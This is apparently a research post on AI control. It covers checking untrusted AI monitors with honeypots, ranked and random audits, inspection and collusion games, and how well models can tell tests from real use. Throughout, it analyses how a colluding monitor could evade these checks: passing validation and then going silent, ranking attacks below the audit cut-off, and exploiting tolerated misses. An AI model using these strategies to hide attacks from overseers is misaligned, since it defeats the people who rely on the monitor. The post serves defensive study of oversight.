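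Finally, even honest monitors may miss a lot of misbehaviour. The untampered Llama model that Rivera and colleagues tested missed 18% of it in their main categories. A developer who expected that rate would have to allow up to 65 misses in 300 to pass 95% of honest monitors. A monitor that withheld reports on a further 2% of the misbehaviour it recognised would then pass 83% of the time instead of 21%, because the normal variation in honest monitors' results would hide its extra misses.

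Using more honeypots makes it easier to distinguish monitors with similar miss rates. To pass 95% of monitors that miss 1% but only 10% of those that miss 2%, the developer needs about 1,240 honeypots and a limit of 18 misses. Testing in stages can reduce the number of honeypots needed. *Attribute Sampling Plans* compares two plans for inspecting a batch. The first takes a single sample of 134 items and allows up to three defects. The second starts with 88 items, and the inspector accepts the batch if at most one is defective, rejects it if four or more are, and otherwise takes another 88. The two plans carry almost the same risks, but the staged one needs fewer items on average.

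Passing such a test may barely change the odds that a monitor is colluding. Suppose one in ten candidate monitors colludes and the developer allows six misses in 300. If the colluding monitors have a total miss rate of 2%, 61% of them pass, and they make up 6.5% of those that pass. If their total miss rate is 1.1%, they make up 9.8%, nearly the same share as before the test. The test removes colluding monitors that miss too many honeypots, but not those that are careful to flag them. NIST stresses that acceptance sampling is mainly meant to decide whether to accept a batch, not to estimate its quality, so a pass should not be treated as an estimate of the monitor's quality either.

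### Fictional weapons in airport X-rays

Airports have long used planted tests on human screeners. Threat image projection inserts a pre-recorded X-ray image of a weapon or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener presses a button to report something suspicious, the system immediately shows whether the item was fictional. A screener's hit rate is the share of fictional items they find, which corresponds to 1 − *f* for a monitor.

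*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) examined whether this score measures anything useful. The study used 1,199,838 events collected over four years from 728 screeners at a European airport. Fictional items appeared in 2.9% of bags, and the screeners knew that the system was tracking their performance.

The researchers first asked how many events are needed for a score to reflect the screener more than luck. For each half-year, they repeatedly split the screeners' events at random into two groups and correlated the two groups' hit rates. The correlation estimates the score's reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between screeners. A longer test is more reliable, and the gain closely followed a standard formula. If a test has reliability *r*, one that is *k* times as long has reliability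 *kr*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

About 100 events per screener were enough for a reliability of 0.7, as long as the average hit rate stayed below 90%. Averaged over all eight half-years, each screener needed 125 events for 0.7, 214 for 0.8 and 481 for 0.9. A reliability of 0.7 is enough for a first indication, but Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 if the score has consequences for the screener, such as compulsory retraining.

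The number of events needed for a reliability of 0.7 rose from 93 in the first half-year to 189 in the last. Hit rates had gone up, through greater skill or familiarity with the images, and the screeners' scores had bunched together near the top. In the earlier *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) advised airports to pool data over time and use a large, representative library of images. Their own scores for cabin baggage reached a reliability of at most 0.58, which the same bunching may explain, since hit rates there were high.

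These numbers do not apply directly to a developer with 300 honeypots. Reliability describes how well a test ranks people who differ, and a test can do that while measuring each person only roughly. If a screener finds 80 of 100 fictional items, their true hit rate is uncertain by about eight percentage points in either direction. That may be enough to identify the weakest screeners, but a developer needs far more precision to tell a 1.1% miss rate from an honest monitor's 1%.

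The airport and the developer also want different test items. To rank screeners, an airport should replace test images that nearly every screener catches. A developer looking for collusion benefits from honeypots that no honest monitor would miss, because a single miss is then strong evidence and the test needs little slack. But a colluding monitor may easily tell such obvious honeypots from the subtle attacks of a capable acting model.

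Buser and colleagues then compared the scores with the results of covert tests, in which recruits tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Across nearly 1,200 tests of about 470 screeners (the paper gives both 1,184 and 1,194 as the number of tests), screeners found the item 79% of the time. Screeners whose hit rate on fictional items was one standard deviation higher had almost 50% higher odds of finding the real item, which would correspond to a rise from 79% to about 85%.

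This is good evidence that the scores measure a real skill, especially as earlier results were mixed. In 2017, Mitroff and colleagues had found a moderate correlation in one data set and none in another. But the difficulty of the individual case mattered much more than the screener's score. In the hardest of three classes of covert test, the odds of success were about an eighth of those in the easiest. Screeners also did better on fictional items than on real ones, perhaps partly because some images look artificial. A 90% score therefore does not mean that a screener will find 90% of real weapons. Likewise, honest monitors' miss rates on honeypots are probably more useful for comparing the skill of two monitors than for predicting how many attacks either will miss.

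### Tests that change the result

Planted cases can also alter the performance they measure. People miss a target more often when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether planted targets counteract it. Students searched for a letter T among similar shapes, and only one display in ten contained a T. In some blocks, the researchers mixed in extra displays, called probes, which always contained a T. After each probe, they showed the student where the T was.

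The students then found more of the ordinary, rare targets without raising more false alarms. In a later experiment with two kinds of target, the hit rate on ordinary displays rose from 68.7% to 74.4%. The probes helped even when the students received no feedback, so Becker and colleagues attribute most of the benefit to the students' impression that targets were more common.

When students had to look for both a T and an O but every probe contained the same letter, they got better at finding only that letter. In a further experiment, 80% of the probes contained the same letter, and eye tracking showed that students looked first at shapes resembling it, which may explain the limited improvement. The subjects were students searching simple letter displays, and Becker and colleagues leave open whether planting a wide range of weapons might improve the search for weapons in general.

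These findings mean that validation with many honeypots would overstate how well a human monitor performs in daily use, when ten attacks are scattered among 10,000 outputs. An AI monitor that scores each output in a fresh context has no record of how many targets came before, so it may not share this weakness. The result for the missing letter applies more easily to AI monitors. A developer who validates a monitor on security holes in code learns little about how it performs on falsified research results.

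### What tests of honest people cannot show

The airport screeners and the students were presumably all trying to find their targets. When they missed one, the likely reasons were difficulty, inattention or fatigue, which affect planted and real targets alike. That is why a screener's score on fictional weapons predicts the result of a covert test.

A colluding monitor that can tell honeypots from real attacks breaks this link, because it has a low honeypot miss rate and a high attack pass rate. A screener paid by a smuggler would behave similarly, finding every fictional gun but letting one particular suitcase through. Two such screeners among the 470 in the covert tests would hardly have changed the odds that Buser and colleagues calculated, and the tests would have exposed them only if they mistook a recruit for the smuggler.

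Validation measures only *f*, and only during the test. To conclude anything about *f* in deployment, the developer has to assume that the monitor would treat the same output the same way in both settings. The equivalent assumption is usually safe in a factory, because the inspector draws the sample from the batch itself and testing a bullet doesn't change how it fires.

Before deployment, the developer cannot sample the monitor's future work, so it has to write the test cases itself. The developer's conclusions from these tests depend on the monitor not behaving differently because it knows it is being validated. Some models can recognise that they are in a test, so the developer cannot assume that the monitor will behave the same way.

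If the condition fails, the monitor need not distinguish honeypots from attacks during validation. It can flag everything that looks harmful, pass as often as an honest monitor (97% of the time with a limit of six misses), and stop flagging attacks once it is deployed. More honeypots would not help, because a monitor using this strategy would flag 300,000 of them just as it would flag 300. The developer would have to keep testing after deployment, with honeypots hidden among the real outputs, so that the monitor could no longer infer which outputs are safe to report from whether it has been deployed.

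## What a limited audit budget adds

Once a monitor is in use, the developer can hide honeypots among the real outputs and have people audit some of the real ones. In the running example, people can audit 100 of the 10,000 outputs the acting model produces each day. How much a colluding monitor can conceal depends largely on how the developer picks those 100.

### From scores to audits

The monitor gives each of the day's outputs a suspicion score, say between 0 and 1. The developer sorts the outputs by score, and people audit the 100 at the top. The lowest score among those 100 is the day's *cut-off*. An output now counts as flagged if the monitor scores it at or above the cut-off.

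A developer could instead audit everything above a fixed score, such as 0.8. A monitor could then protect attacks by scoring everything leniently. If it halved all its scores, none would exceed 0.5 and people would audit nothing. Under a fixed budget, halving every score makes no difference, because the order of the outputs stays the same and people still audit the top 100.

A monitor could also give every output the same score. If the developer breaks ties at random, each output has a 1% chance of an audit, and people have about a 10% chance of examining at least one of the ten attacks. The attacks would probably get through, but about 99% of the honeypots would also go unaudited, so the developer would discard the monitor within a day.

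To hide an attack, the monitor has to rank at least 100 other outputs above it, while keeping the honeypots in the top 100 so that it stays in service. It has plenty of harmless outputs to fill the other places. Even an honest monitor's top 100 contains about 90 harmless outputs on a day with ten attacks, and 100 on a day with none. Auditors who find no attacks in the top 100 therefore can't tell whether the acting model behaved well or the monitor hid the acting model's attacks.

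Auditing further down the ranking helps mainly against honest mistakes. If an honest monitor ranks an attack 150th, people will find it once the budget covers the top 200. But a colluding monitor can rank the same attack 5,000th, where the larger budget still doesn't reach it.

### Judging honeypots at the same cut-off

The developer knows which outputs are honeypots, so it can remove them from the ranking before people start auditing so that they don't use up any audits. The developer still has to decide what counts as catching a honeypot.

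Suppose the developer counts a honeypot as caught whenever its score is above 0.5, but people audit only the day's 100 highest-scoring outputs, which all score above 0.8. A monitor that gave every harmful output a 0.6 would be credited with catching every honeypot, yet no attack would reach an auditor. It would not have to distinguish attacks from honeypots. The developer can prevent this by counting a honeypot as caught only if its score would have put it among the 100 audited outputs. A monitor that gives every harmful output a 0.6 then misses all the honeypots as well as all the attacks.

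The same rule should apply to the 300 honeypots in upfront validation. No daily ranking exists at that stage, but the developer can run the monitor on ordinary past work and find the score that only 1% of outputs exceed. This is an estimate, and the monitor may score differently once deployed, so the developer should judge later honeypots by the actual cut-off on the day they appear.

### Ranked audits, random audits and honeypots

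The next table compares three ways the developer could use its effort in the running example, assuming that people always recognise an attack when they audit one.

| Use of effort | What it can find | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Audit the outputs with the highest scores | attacks that the monitor ranks high | 99% of attacks if the monitor is honest, none if it hides them all |
| Audit 20 random outputs from the rest | any attack, whatever its score | a given hidden attack 0.2% of the time |
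| Plant 50 honeypots a day | misses by the monitor, but no attacks | every missed honeypot |

The developer reassigns 20 of its 100 daily audits from the top of the ranking to random outputs, so people examine the 80 outputs with the highest scores and 20 of the other 9,920. Each of those 9,920 has a 0.2% chance of being audited, and the monitor cannot lower that chance further. If ten of them are attacks, people have a 2% chance of finding at least one. If the acting model hid ten attacks every day, the chance of finding at least one within 30 days would be about 45%. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of ten attacks in a single day, people would have to audit about a quarter of all outputs.

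Finding even one attack that the monitor let through is still strong evidence of collusion. An honest monitor would miss such an attack 1% of the time, while a monitor that hides every attack would always let it through, so the finding multiplies the odds of collusion by 100. If one in ten monitors colludes, the probability that this one does rises from 10% to 92%. This calculation assumes that the acting model attacks equally often under either kind of monitor. The result also depends on how rarely an honest monitor misses attacks. With the 18% miss rate that Rivera and colleagues measured for an untampered Llama model, the probability would rise only to 38%.

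Honeypots produce evidence much faster. A monitor that flagged everything harmful during validation and stopped once it was deployed would miss all 50 honeypots on its first day. Over 30 days, a monitor would face 1,500 honeypots. By the formula used for validation, it would have a 95% chance of catching them all only if its miss rate were at most 0.0034%, or one in about 29,000, which is a fifth of the rate allowed with 300 honeypots.

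An honest monitor with a 1% miss rate would miss 15 of the 1,500 honeypots on average, so the developer has to tolerate up to 22 misses to keep at least 95% of honest monitors for the month. A colluding monitor that honestly overlooks 1% can deliberately miss about another 0.05%, half of what validation allowed, and still survive 95% of the time. Less careful monitors do much worse than they did in validation. The monitor that stays silent on a random 2% of the harmful outputs it recognises had a one-in-five chance of passing validation, but in a month of use it would miss about 45 honeypots, twice the limit.

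Planting honeypots doesn't use the audit budget, but somebody has to write 1,500 of them a month, and they measure only the honeypot miss rate. Of the three methods, only random audits can find an attack that a colluding monitor has hidden, which is a reason to keep some even though each is unlikely to find one. Giving up the audits of items ranked 81st to 100th to make room for them loses little, because an honest monitor will rarely rank an attack in that range.

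### Spreading inspections over time

Arms-control researchers have studied how an inspector should spread a few visits over many opportunities to cheat. In a game that the mathematician Melvin Dresher analysed in 1962, an inspector has *m* inspections for *n* periods. The inspectee sees each inspection as it happens and chooses when to break the rules. If the inspector visits in the same period as a violation, the inspector always detects it and the game ends. Dresher solved the game for an inspectee who plans a single violation and for one who violates as often as possible. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) allows any number of violations with different rewards. In one of its examples, an inspectee steals nuclear material in stages, and the theft that completes a bomb is the most valuable.

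Suppose the inspector can make one visit in three days, and the inspectee would lose as much by getting caught as it would gain from a successful violation. The inspector's best plan is to visit on the first day with probability 1/4, on the second with 1/4 and on the third with 1/2. The last day gets more weight because an inspectee who waits may see the visit used up early and can then violate freely.

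In general, if a caught violation costs the inspectee *b* times what success would have gained, the inspector should inspect in the current period with probability

*p* = *S*(*n* − 1, *m* − 1) / *S*(*n*, *m*), where *S*(*n*, *m*) = Σ C(*n*, *i*) · *b*ᵐ⁻ⁱ, summed over *i* = 0, 1, …, *m*

When *b* is zero, an inspection stops the violation but adds no penalty. The formula then reduces to *m*/*n*, and every choice of *m* periods is equally likely. With outputs in place of periods, this is the plan of drawing 20 outputs at random from 9,920.

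The formula doesn't depend on how many violations the inspectee plans. This is useful to a developer, who doesn't know how many attacks to expect or how many have already succeeded. Von Stengel proves that the inspector can ignore this number only if the penalty for each violation is proportional to its reward. That condition may not hold for an acting model that loses the same thing, such as its deployment, whenever it is caught.

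Von Stengel also considers an inspector who can commit to a random schedule, using something like a roulette wheel that others can verify. The inspectee then loses nothing by waiting, so it obeys the rules as long as any inspections remain. When they run out, it violates in every remaining period, up to the number it planned.

A developer can avoid this by hiding from the acting model when audits happen and how many are left. If the developer draws the 20 random audits after the day's work has finished, the model can't know at any point in the day that it is safe. Von Stengel similarly suggests that treaties could fix an overall frequency of inspections instead of a number.

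### Choosing what to audit

Outputs also differ in how much harm an attack on them could do. Blocki, Christin and colleagues (2013), in *Audit Games*, consider a defender who must decide where to look, such as a hospital whose employees may open patients' records without good reason. The hospital can audit one of *n* targets, here record accesses. It commits to a probability *p* of auditing each target and to a punishment *x* for anyone it catches. The employee knows the plan and attacks the target with the highest expected value:

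*p* · (value if audited − *x*) + (1 − *p*) · (value if not audited)

Suppose three targets are worth 9, 6 and 1 points to the attacker, but nothing if the hospital audits them, and the hospital loses whatever the attacker gains. Without punishment, the hospital does best to audit the first target with probability 60% and the second with 40%. Both are then worth 3.6 points to the attacker on average. The third gets no audits because it is worth only 1 point even when unprotected. Adding a punishment of 3 points lowers the attacker's best average result to about 2.1.

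Punishment also harms the defender. Blocki and colleagues give the example of heavy fines, which create a negative work environment and reduce productivity, and they subtract a loss proportional to *x* from the defender's payoff whether or not the hospital catches anyone. An AI developer that threatens to withdraw a model after a few misses faces a comparable loss, because it will sometimes withdraw an honest one.

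The defender in this game publishes a plan that works even though the attacker knows it, but the defender needs to know what each target is worth to the attacker. A developer who audits the top of a ranking relies on the monitor's scores to estimate this, and a colluding monitor can distort them. The developer could base part of its plan on facts that the monitor doesn't supply, such as whether an output changes access permissions. If 500 of the 9,920 unflagged outputs do so, choosing 20 of those 500 at random gives each a 4% chance of being audited, compared with 0.2% if the 20 were chosen from all unflagged outputs. The acting model would then have a reason to attack elsewhere, so this helps only if attacks elsewhere do much less damage.

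A developer may also be able to check less than its total audit budget suggests. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2014) gives the defender several auditors, each of whom can examine only some of the targets. If only one group of auditors can examine a set of targets, the audit probabilities in that set cannot add up to more than the number of audits the group can carry out. Suppose 2,000 of the day's outputs need a security specialist and the specialists can do ten audits. Random selection then gives each of those outputs at most a 0.5% chance of being audited, even if the other auditors have time to spare.

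### Internal and external auditors

In these games, the inspector may look in the wrong place but never lies. *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarrée, 1993) models a company whose internal auditor costs nothing but may collude with the manager. The shareholders can also hire an external auditor, who is expensive but never colludes. The paper shows that the best contract may involve sending the external auditor at random.

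The manager in such models knows how capable he is, but the shareholders don't. A capable manager can pretend to be less capable and meet an easy target with little effort. Suppose this is worth 100 to him. An internal auditor could expose him, but the manager will pay up to 100 for a false report. The shareholders could outbid him by paying the auditor 100 for the truth, but then they gain nothing, because the auditor receives what the manager used to keep.

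The shareholders do save something if a bribe loses part of its value before it reaches the auditor, for example because he and the manager have to hide it. Suzuki (2011), in *A Three-Tier Agency Model with Collusive Auditing*, assumes that the auditor finds proof with probability *p* and that a bribe of 1 is worth only *k* to him. The shareholders then have to pay him only *k* × 100 for his proof. If *p* is 0.6 and *k* is 0.8, their expected cost when the manager is capable is 88 instead of 100, with 40 for the cases without proof and 48 for the auditor's rewards.

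An external auditor can save the shareholders more. Suppose an external audit costs 150 and always uncovers the truth, and an internal auditor caught lying loses 500. (These figures are invented and leave out most of Kofman and Lawarrée's model.) An external audit every time would cost more than the manager's 100. But if the shareholders order one after only one in six of the internal auditor's favourable reports, a lie costs the internal auditor 83 on average, so he wants at least that much as a bribe. The manager keeps his 100 only five times in six, so a false report is worth no more than 83 to him. If external audits are slightly more frequent, the two can no longer agree on a bribe. The internal auditor then tells the truth, and the shareholders pay about 25 per favourable report for external audits.

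Fining the manager more heavily can make this harder. If he also has to pay 200 when exposed, a manager who has lied has 300 at stake and will offer a larger bribe. The shareholders then need external audits three times in eight instead of one in six. For this reason, Kofman and Lawarrée find that maximum deterrence is not desirable, even if punishments have no upper limit. They also find that auditors are useful only if they have good information and the manager has a lot to lose.

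### Cheap monitors and scarce human audits

Like an internal auditor, an untrusted monitor is cheap, reads everything and may side with the party it checks. Human audits are more like external audits, which are costly and presumably honest. Under the model, the developer has a reason to use both, because human audits can discourage the monitor from lying about outputs that people never examine, provided that the monitor has something to lose.

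The comparison fails, however, because the developer's audits are much less likely to expose a lie. The company's external auditor checks one report about one manager, so ordering an audit one time in six gives a lie a one-in-six chance of exposure. The developer's 20 random audits have to cover 9,920 outputs, which lowers the chance to about 0.2%. At that rate, the internal auditor in the example would have to lose almost 50,000 for a lie, nearly 500 times what the manager stands to gain, before bribery stopped paying. An AI developer can't impose such a penalty, since it can at most withdraw or retrain the monitor.

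Honeypots partly solve this problem, because a missed honeypot is always detected. But they deter the monitor only to the extent that it can't tell them from real attacks. An external audit, by contrast, works even if the internal auditor knows which manager is cheating.

The shareholders' method also works by raising the price of a bribe, and a monitor that shares the acting model's aim doesn't need one.

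Human auditors may not be as reliable as the model's external auditor. People can overlook a subtle attack, and if they rely on an AI model to explain what they are reading, that model may need its own auditor. In *A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence* (1996), Kofman and Lawarrée drop the assumption that anyone is incorruptible. The principal, who represents the shareholders, sends two supervisors who could both be bribed. If their reports differ, the principal punishes the liar and rewards the other. The manager has at most 100 for bribes, or 50 each, so a punishment and a reward slightly above 50 are enough to make both supervisors tell the truth.

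Sending two supervisors every time is expensive, so the principal may want to send the second only occasionally. With plausible rewards and punishments, this fails if the supervisors always know who came first, and also if they never know. It works if the principal sometimes tells the second supervisor that he is second, without letting the manager know whether he has been told. An informed second supervisor knows he can collect the reward by exposing the first, and after paying one bribe the manager can't afford to outbid that reward. It would be harder to turn two AI monitors against each other if they were copies of one model that valued the attack's success above any reward.

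Kofman and Lawarrée's *On the optimality of allowing collusion* (1996) comes closer to the developer's position, because the principal doesn't know whether the auditor is honest. In their model, deterring collusion is expensive because the principal has to reward honest auditors as well as dishonest ones for refusing bribes. But if the principal allows collusion, the dishonest auditors weaken deterrence. A developer that plants honeypots faces a similar choice when deciding how many misses to tolerate.

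### Keeping to a random plan

All these results assume that the developer carries out the audits it has planned. Khalil and Lawarrée (2006) examine a principal that can't commit to auditing. They find that an auditor whose independence is fairly easy to compromise can then be useless, even when sanctions for fraud are very stiff. They conclude that such a principal has a reason to want independent external audits.

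Random audit plans are especially easy to abandon. Pollrich (2017) points out in *Mediated audits* that outsiders can hardly check whether a principal is sticking to one. If people audit no random outputs on a given day, the reason may be chance or neglect. The principal may also lose interest in paying for an audit once it has the other side's report.

After a quiet month, an AI developer would be tempted to replace its random audits with audits of the top-ranked outputs. Its staff would have made 600 random audits without finding an attack, while the same hours spent at the top of the ranking might have turned up ordinary bugs. But by the rule of three, 600 clean audits rule out only attack rates above 0.5% of the unflagged outputs, so the acting model could still have hidden almost 50 attacks a day. To hold itself to random audits, the developer could let an outside party draw the 20 outputs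 each evening and publish how many of them people had examined.

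## How well the monitor must tell real attacks from honeypots

In the running example, a colluding monitor has to let ten attacks through and flag 300 honeypots. With *m* attacks and *n* honeypots, the chance of making no mistakes at all is

P(no mistakes) = *s*ᵐ · (1 − *f*)ⁿ

provided that the monitor's errors are independent of each other.

Suppose the monitor needs a 95% chance of getting all the attacks right and a 95% chance of getting all the honeypots right, for about a 90% chance of both. Then *s*¹⁰ must be at least 0.95, so *s* must be at least 99.5%. As in validation, *f* must be at most 0.017%. The monitor can therefore mistake about one attack in 200 for a honeypot, but only about one honeypot in 5,850 for an attack. Its attack pass rate must be about 5,800 times its honeypot miss rate.

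That ratio depends far more on the number of honeypots than on the number of attacks. With 3,000 honeypots it would be about 58,000, whereas doubling the number of attacks would barely change it. A ratio of about 400 is enough if each half of the plan needs only a 50% chance of success, but then both halves succeed only one time in four.

The ratio the monitor needs also falls if its errors come in clusters. Suppose the 300 honeypots are 30 scenarios with ten variants each, and the ten attacks are so alike that the monitor gets all of them right or all of them wrong. It then makes 30 independent decisions about honeypots and one about attacks, and the ratio drops to about 560.

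### Likelihood ratios

Whether the monitor can reach such a ratio depends on the likelihood ratio of what it observes. For an observation *x*, this is

*L*(*x*) = P(*x* | attack) / P(*x* | honeypot)

Suppose a feature appears in 90% of attacks and 3% of honeypots, a likelihood ratio of 30. Honeypots outnumber attacks by 30 to one in the running example, so a harmful output with this feature is equally likely to be an attack or a honeypot. A monitor that never flagged outputs with this feature would let through nine of the ten attacks on average, but it would also miss about nine honeypots, which exceeds even the lenient limit of six.

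Several weak clues can combine into a strong one. If features occur independently, their likelihood ratios multiply, so three features that are each 18 times as common in attacks as in honeypots give a combined ratio of 5,832. That would be enough for the monitor if nearly every attack had all three.

By the Neyman–Pearson lemma (1933), the monitor lets through the most attacks for a given honeypot miss rate by staying silent whenever *L*(*x*) exceeds a cut-off. Each kind of output on which it stays silent lets some attacks through but also adds to the honeypots it misses. It therefore does best to start with the kinds that let through the most attacks per missed honeypot and stop when it reaches the given miss rate.

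So *s*/*f* cannot exceed the highest likelihood ratio of any output. If a developer could make honeypots so realistic that no output had a ratio above 100, a monitor limited to an *f* of 0.017% could let through at most 1.7% of attacks, however well it reasoned.

### The ROC curve

A monitor that lowers its cut-off stays silent more often, so both *s* and *f* rise. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots *s* against *f* for every possible cut-off. If the monitor can't tell attacks from honeypots, the curve is a diagonal on which *s* equals *f*. The better it can tell them apart, the more steeply the curve rises where *f* is close to zero.

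Researchers usually summarise the curve by the area under it, the AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination. *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers*, a review of medical tests, gives two interpretations of the AUC. Applied to the monitor, it is the chance that a randomly chosen attack looks more like an attack to the monitor than a randomly chosen honeypot does, and also the average of *s* over all values of *f* from 0 to 100%.

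To get from the AUC to a value of *s*, one has to assume a shape for the curve. A common choice is the binormal model, which *Sample size and power analysis for ROC AUC differences in diagnostic tests* sets out for medical data. Suppose the monitor privately rates how genuine each harmful output looks. In the simplest version of the model, the ratings of attacks and of honeypots each follow a bell curve, both curves have the same width, and their centres lie *d* standard deviations apart. Then

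AUC = Φ(*d*/√2) and *s* = Φ(*d* − *z*)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and *z* is the cut-off, in standard deviations above the average honeypot.

An *f* of 0.017% puts the cut-off 3.58 standard deviations above the average honeypot. With an AUC of 0.90, the average attack lies only 1.81 standard deviations above the average honeypot, so about 4% of attacks exceed the cut-off. With an AUC of 0.99, about 39% do, but the chance that all ten attacks get through is still below one in 10,000. To reach an *s* of 99.5%, the monitor would need an AUC of about 0.999993, which means it would rank a random honeypot above a random attack only seven times in a million.

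### How slack loosens the demand

These figures are for a developer who tolerates no misses. With the limit of six misses in 300, a monitor can miss 1.1% of honeypots in total and still pass 95% of the time. How much this helps a colluding monitor depends on how many honeypots it overlooks by mistake. The table shows the share of attacks it can let through under the equal bell curves.

| AUC | No misses tolerated | Six tolerated, monitor overlooks 1% | Six tolerated, monitor overlooks nothing |
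|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 4% | 11% | 32% |
| 0.95 | 10% | 23% | 51% |
| 0.99 | 39% | 58% | 84% |

A monitor that overlooks nothing benefits most, because it can use its whole allowance on honeypots that it mistakes for real attacks. Its cut-off falls from 3.58 to 2.29 standard deviations, and the ratio it needs between *s* and *f* falls from 5,800 to about 90. With an AUC of 0.99, it would get all ten attacks through 18% of the time.

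Planting more honeypots does little against such a monitor. With 1,500 honeypots in a month and a limit of 22 misses, the monitor can still miss about 1.05% of them, so at an AUC of 0.90 it lets through 31% of attacks instead of 32%. The developer would gain more by finding out how well its monitors can perform, because it allows misses to account for errors that this monitor does not make.

If honest monitors miss attacks often, a colluding monitor needs much less skill at telling real attacks from honeypots. A developer who expects the untampered Llama model's 18% miss rate tolerates 65 misses in 300 honeypots, so a colluding monitor that misses none by accident can deliberately miss about 18% of them. With an AUC of 0.90, it can then let through 82% of attacks. With an AUC of 0.99, it can let through 99%, and all ten attacks succeed in getting past it about nine times in ten.

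### Why the average can mislead

All these conversions depend on the bell curves. The AUC gives equal weight to every value of *f*, but a colluding monitor can use only the left-hand edge of the ROC curve. The part of the curve up to an *f* of 0.017% contributes at most 0.00017 to the AUC, so it can take almost any shape without noticeably changing the AUC. The next table describes three monitors that all have an AUC of 0.90.

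| What the monitor can recognise | Attacks it lets through at an *f* of 0.017% |
|---|---|
| 80% of attacks are unmistakable, and the rest look exactly like honeypots | 80% |
| The ratings follow two equal bell curves | 4% |
| 10% of honeypots look more genuine than any attack, and the rest look less genuine than any attack | none |

Privacy researchers have faced the same problem in membership inference, where an attacker tries to work out whether a particular example was in a model's training data. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien et al., 2021) examined a simple method that was right 60% of the time overall. Among the 1% of examples it most confidently identified as training data, it was right only 48% of the time, worse than a coin toss. Its overall success came from identifying examples that were not training data, and it was always right about the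 1% it most confidently put in that group.

Carlini and colleagues contrast this with a hypothetical method that recognises 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses about everyone else. Its AUC barely exceeds that of pure guessing, yet it completely breaches the privacy of those few. They therefore recommend reporting how many cases a method identifies at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%. *ImpMIA* (2025) gives a later example, in which two methods have the same AUC of about 0.81 but one fails at low false-positive rates.

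A colluding monitor can safely stay silent on an output if it is sure the output is a real attack. Being sure that some other outputs are honeypots doesn't help, because it still has to flag the ones it is unsure about. If only 1% of all possible attacks were unmistakable and the monitor couldn't tell the rest from honeypots, its AUC would be about 0.505. An acting model that knew which attacks were unmistakable could still use only those and get every one through. If it needed only one success, even fewer unmistakable attacks would be enough.

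### Whether models can tell tests from real use

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how well models distinguish honeypots from real attacks. The closest evidence is about *evaluation awareness*, a model's ability to recognise that it, or another model, is being tested.

In 2025, Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of how well models can tell evaluations from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that Needham's team collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked nine leading models to classify each one. The best AUC was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts in which a model worked as an agent.

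Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with newer models and material. They assembled 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and had 12 models judge them. Each judge answered up to five questions about a transcript, such as whether its purpose was to get something done or to measure the model. The transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to an evaluation. AUCs ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6.

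If a monitor could tell honeypots from attacks as well as Claude Opus 4.6 told these transcripts apart, and the bell curves held, it could pass about 3% of attacks with no misses tolerated, or 29% with six tolerated and no honest errors. But the study has too few transcripts to show whether the left-hand edge of the real curve follows the bell shape. With 413 evaluation transcripts, the smallest error rate above zero that a judge can record is one in 413, or 0.24%, which is 14 times the *f* of 0.017% that the monitor needs. To confirm an *f* that low by the rule of three, researchers would need about 17,500 evaluation transcripts without a single error.

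Models are getting better at detecting evaluations, which favours the monitor. In each of the three commercial model families that Li and colleagues tested, the newest model had the highest AUC, and OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models since. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that detection improves with model size, following a power law, in several open-weights model families.

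Some of a monitor's ability to tell real attacks from honeypots comes from clues that a careful developer could remove. Li and colleagues had six models generate transcripts of real use and then judge how closely the transcripts resembled real use. Every judge rated those of Claude Opus 4.5 the most realistic, and the identity of the model that wrote a transcript explained about 11% of the variation in scores. Judges from the writer's own family gave almost the same scores as other judges, so the writer's style seems to have mattered more than whether a judge recognized a model from its own family. This effect complicates studies of evaluation awareness, because style has nothing to do with whether a transcript is a test. It also suggests that honeypots written by people or by another model may differ in style from the acting model's attacks.

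### When tests and real use contain the same tasks

The transcripts in these two studies also differ in subject. An exam question looks like a test no matter who asks it. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tried to remove this difference in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*. They took records of AISI staff using Claude Code, a coding agent, and wrote summaries of the tasks. They then had models carry out the same tasks in a simulated environment, where another model played the user and supplied the results of every command.

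Most of the models did worse than chance at picking out the simulated transcript when shown it alongside a real one. The best, a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. This corresponds to an AUC of about 0.62, because the AUC is the chance of ranking a random pair correctly. Under the bell-curve assumption, a monitor with that AUC could let through fewer than 0.1% of attacks if no misses are tolerated, and about 3% if six are tolerated and it makes no honest errors.

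The models did much better when Souly and colleagues replaced the simulated everyday tasks with scenarios designed to tempt a model into sabotaging safety research. In their explanations, the models often noted that these situations were more sensitive and had higher stakes than the real transcripts. The researchers call this *task-driven* awareness and distinguish it from *environment-driven* awareness, which comes from flaws in the simulation such as implausible command results.

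A monitor would gain little from this kind of awareness. The models in the AISI study were comparing tempting scenarios with ordinary work, so the danger of the situation was a clue. A colluding monitor has to tell honeypots from real attacks, and both are dangerous. Souly and colleagues make a similar point about evaluations. If tests and real use contain the same tasks, a suspicious task will arouse the same suspicion in both, so the test still represents real behaviour. The values of *s* and *f* depend on whether a honeypot looks *more* like a test than an attack does.

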